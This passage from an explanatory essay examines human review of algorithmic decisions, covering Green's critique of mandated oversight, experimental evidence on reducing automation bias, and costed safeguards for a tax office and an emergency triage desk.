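Green argues that if reviewers can't catch errors, requiring review only makes a flawed algorithm look safe. He criticises a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing people, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score can't improve sentencing unless it changes some sentences. If the court didn't trust the score enough to let it change a sentence, there was little reason to show it to judges.

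He also argues that a review rule makes it easier for senior officials to shift blame for a system's errors onto the reviewer. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have done better, but senior officials had chosen the system. Elish describes a similar pattern in her work on the "moral crumple zone".

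People can catch some of the errors that automated systems make. Staff at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline caught many scores that were too low, and experienced staff in HMRC's pilot removed hundreds of doubtful matches before anyone lost a payment. Green mentions the Allegheny County study but gives more weight to evidence of harmful overrides. It is also hard to tell from detention rates alone whether a judge's override was a mistake, because judges have to consider more than the risk the algorithm predicts.

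The evidence suggests only that people catch some errors when they have time, relevant experience and records that contradict the system. A rule requiring human review doesn't provide these. In the invented tax office, the careful official and the deferential one both reviewed every flagged claim, so both would have satisfied such a rule.

That is enough to support Green's warning about false security. His point about blame is weaker in Estonia, where the authority is responsible for the decision anyway. Human review also can't fix a bad rule such as Robodebt's income averaging, however careful the reviewer is.

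Green would keep human oversight, but he proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show evidence that its staff can oversee it. Before the agency used the algorithm on real cases, researchers would test it with lay people and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the algorithm.

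A hospital could test how well nurses oversee PAC+, the Singaporean triage tool, by giving 40 of them 30 written cases each, some with deliberately wrong scores. At two minutes a case, the test would take 40 hours of nurses' time in total. That seems a small amount of time to spend before using a tool that could send patients to the back of the queue.

Nurses may be more careful in a test than at the end of a night shift, and they may defer more to a tool that has usually been right for months. Passing the test would not prove that oversight works in practice, but failing it would be a strong reason to change the tool or the procedure before patients are at risk. Green's proposal could also delay a tool that would help people, so the amount of testing should depend on how much harm a wrong output could do.

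Green suggests leaving a decision mainly to an algorithm when the algorithm has proved trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, because too much human involvement could make the results worse. Estonia's routine income tax refunds may be an example, since an official who approved thousands of correct refunds a week would cost money and might catch almost no errors.

### Which measures have worked?

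Researchers have tested several ways to reduce over-reliance, but mostly in laboratories and rarely with public officials. The table ranks the measures by how well the evidence supports them.

| Measure | Evidence that it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement before advice | Several favourable experiments | Failed in a test on psychiatric risk |
| Answering for accuracy | One favourable student experiment | No significant effect when researchers imposed it on pilots |
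| Lower workload | Time pressure increases some forms of reliance | Little evidence on the benefits of extra staff |
| Planted test errors | One small training experiment | Little evidence from offices or hospitals |
| Explanations | Help if they make checking easier | Can make wrong advice more convincing |
| General training | Some improvement | Does not remove the bias |
| Published override data | No trial | Easy to misread or manipulate |

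Cognitive forcing designs make people think before accepting advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) compared three such designs with ordinary AI explanations and with no AI, in an experiment with 199 people. One design asked people to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only on request. Taken together, the three designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. Participants liked the most effective designs least, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more on average.

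In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo and colleagues (2024) report a similar result from an experiment closer to government work. Participants judged defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy more when it came before they made their own judgement than after.

The evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce bias among 373 participants who judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The failure was clearest among people who dislike effortful thinking. The designs may have failed because stopping to think helps only when people have something useful to check the output against. A tax official can compare a flag with an invoice, but there may be no single document that contradicts a forecast of violence.

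Recording a judgement first also has drawbacks. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks can use up scarce time, become a formality, or make people more attached to a mistaken first view. In the last case, the safeguard would reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion. A trial should therefore include both correct and wrong advice, and count how often people reject correct advice as well as how often they accept wrong advice.

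Some designs give people useful information but no recommendation at first. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) says this can help them consider other options, but criticises existing versions because the information still explains only the machine's choice. For example, a tax official who sees five reasons to suspect a claim and none to accept it can probably guess the software's recommendation.

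Holding people accountable for their accuracy has narrower support. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) used a simulated flight task like their earlier one. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. The benefit therefore depends on what people are accountable for, and an office that checks only how many files its officials close may not get it.

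The experiment involved students, and an earlier attempt to make professional pilots accountable had no significant effect. Officials should be accountable for wrongly refusing claims as well as for wrongly paying them, or they will have a reason to accept incorrect flags.

The evidence for lowering workloads is mostly indirect. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that people skip independent checks more often when they have a lot to think about. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues also relied more on the AI's estimates under time pressure. These results suggest that cutting review time is risky, but they don't show how much hiring more reviewers would help.

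Planted errors can serve as training or as a test. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) reports a laboratory experiment with 24 people, some of whom saw a decision aid fail during training. Those participants checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely. The study was very small, but its result makes sense because someone who has seen a tool make a mistake knows what to look for.

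Planted errors have a big advantage over ordinary records as a test because the office knows the right answer. If officials refuse 15 of 50 sound claims that carry planted false flags, the estimated error rate is 30%, give or take about 13 percentage points. With 200 claims, the margin falls to about 6 points. The office would still need a comparison group to show that the flags caused the refusals.

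*AI Watchdog* found, across five studies with 731 participants, that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. This helps explain why explanations can fail in expert work. A dermatologist may need as much skill to judge whether a cited article supports a diagnosis as to make the diagnosis. When a system flags a claim, a link to the exact invoice would be more useful than a paragraph about why the claim looks suspicious.

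General training also has limits. In the 2025 trial in Pakistan, doctors trained in AI still did worse when some of the advice was wrong. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may have prevented a larger loss. The EU has softened its training rule in the AI Act, which originally required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and now requires them to support its development.

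No trial seems to have tested whether publishing override data reduces over-reliance. Publishing it could help auditors notice an office where officials almost never disagree with the software. But a target for overrides would be harmful, because officials could meet it by rejecting flags at random. Green notes that some official guidance treats frequent agreement as a sign that human review isn't meaningful, although officials should agree often with an accurate tool. An office should publish override rates only alongside the results of independent rechecks.

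### At a VAT refund check

A tax office should begin by hiding the software's score and reasons until the official has examined the file and recorded a provisional decision. This achieves little if officials know they receive only flagged claims.

The office could mix unflagged claims in with the flagged ones, but checking them would take a lot of staff time. In the invented office with 650 flagged claims, suppose that each file takes 20 minutes. Adding 650 unflagged claims would take another 217 hours and uncover about three faulty ones, because only 40 of the 9,350 unflagged claims are faulty. Adding just 65 would take about 22 hours, but officials would then know that ten in every eleven files carried a flag. The larger mixture therefore makes more sense as a temporary trial than as a permanent procedure.

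Officials should also be accountable for the accuracy of their decisions. A senior colleague could recheck 65 decisions a year without seeing the flag or the first official's decision. This would take another 22 hours. The reviewer should give wrongful refusals as much attention as false claims that the office paid, and should discuss the results with the official. These reviews would take experienced staff away from difficult cases.

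Reviewing fifty planted false flags on closed claims would take about 17 hours. Managers should tell officials beforehand that test cases exist. They should use the results to assess the office, not to punish individuals, because an official who got two of only five test cases wrong may have been unlucky. The office must also keep test cases out of its model's training data, or the model could learn from the planted errors.

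These three measures, with the larger mixture, would take about 256 hours. If they turned deferential officials into careful ones, the office would wrongly refuse 319 fewer claims, and avoiding each wrongful refusal would take less than an hour. No trial supports expecting an effect that large. With a tenth of the effect, avoiding each one would take about eight hours, which could still be worthwhile for a €22,000 refund but not for a €60 one. The office should start with large claims and measure the effect before extending the measures to small ones.

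### At an emergency triage desk

A triage desk can use the same measures, but its staff have less time and their mistakes can be fatal. Since a nurse using PAC+ already chooses a category first, the software could hide its suggestion until she has saved her choice. This would add almost no work, but a nurse who had missed something might stick to her first choice despite a correct warning, so she should be able to move a patient to a more urgent category with one click.

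Bengio and colleagues report that extra work discourages people from correcting an AI. A hospital should therefore require a small extra step to accept a risky suggestion, such as moving a patient to a less urgent category, and not to reject it. The nurse could keep her own category by doing nothing, but would have to confirm that the patient had no sudden weakness, severe pain or confusion before accepting a less urgent one. If this check took 15 seconds for each of 200 patients a day, it would use 50 minutes of nurses' time. It would also discourage nurses from accepting some correct suggestions, so the tool would do less to relieve crowding.

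That short check could do more good than a long explanation, because the risk score doesn't include any of those three symptoms and a nurse can see or ask about them in seconds. But if the same message appears for every patient, she may soon confirm it without reading it. The hospital would need to observe nurses at work, since ticked boxes wouldn't show that anyone had checked for the symptoms.

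A hospital could have nurses practice with actors or written cases, including some patients whom the score wrongly rates as low-risk. It shouldn't plant wrong scores on real patients. An hour of practice every three months for 60 nurses would take 240 hours a year, and the hospital would have to cover their shifts. When senior clinicians review real triage decisions, they should look for patients who waited too long as well as those who were moved ahead unnecessarily.

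Hiring more staff would be the most expensive measure. Keeping one extra nurse at the desk for all 168 hours of the week would take about five full-time posts, while covering only the busiest eight hours of each day would take about two. A hospital that couldn't afford either could switch off the software's suggestions to lower a patient's priority whenever nurses had too little time to check them. The department would lose the tool's help when it was most crowded, but nurses wouldn't have to judge in a few seconds whether the software was wrong about a possible stroke.
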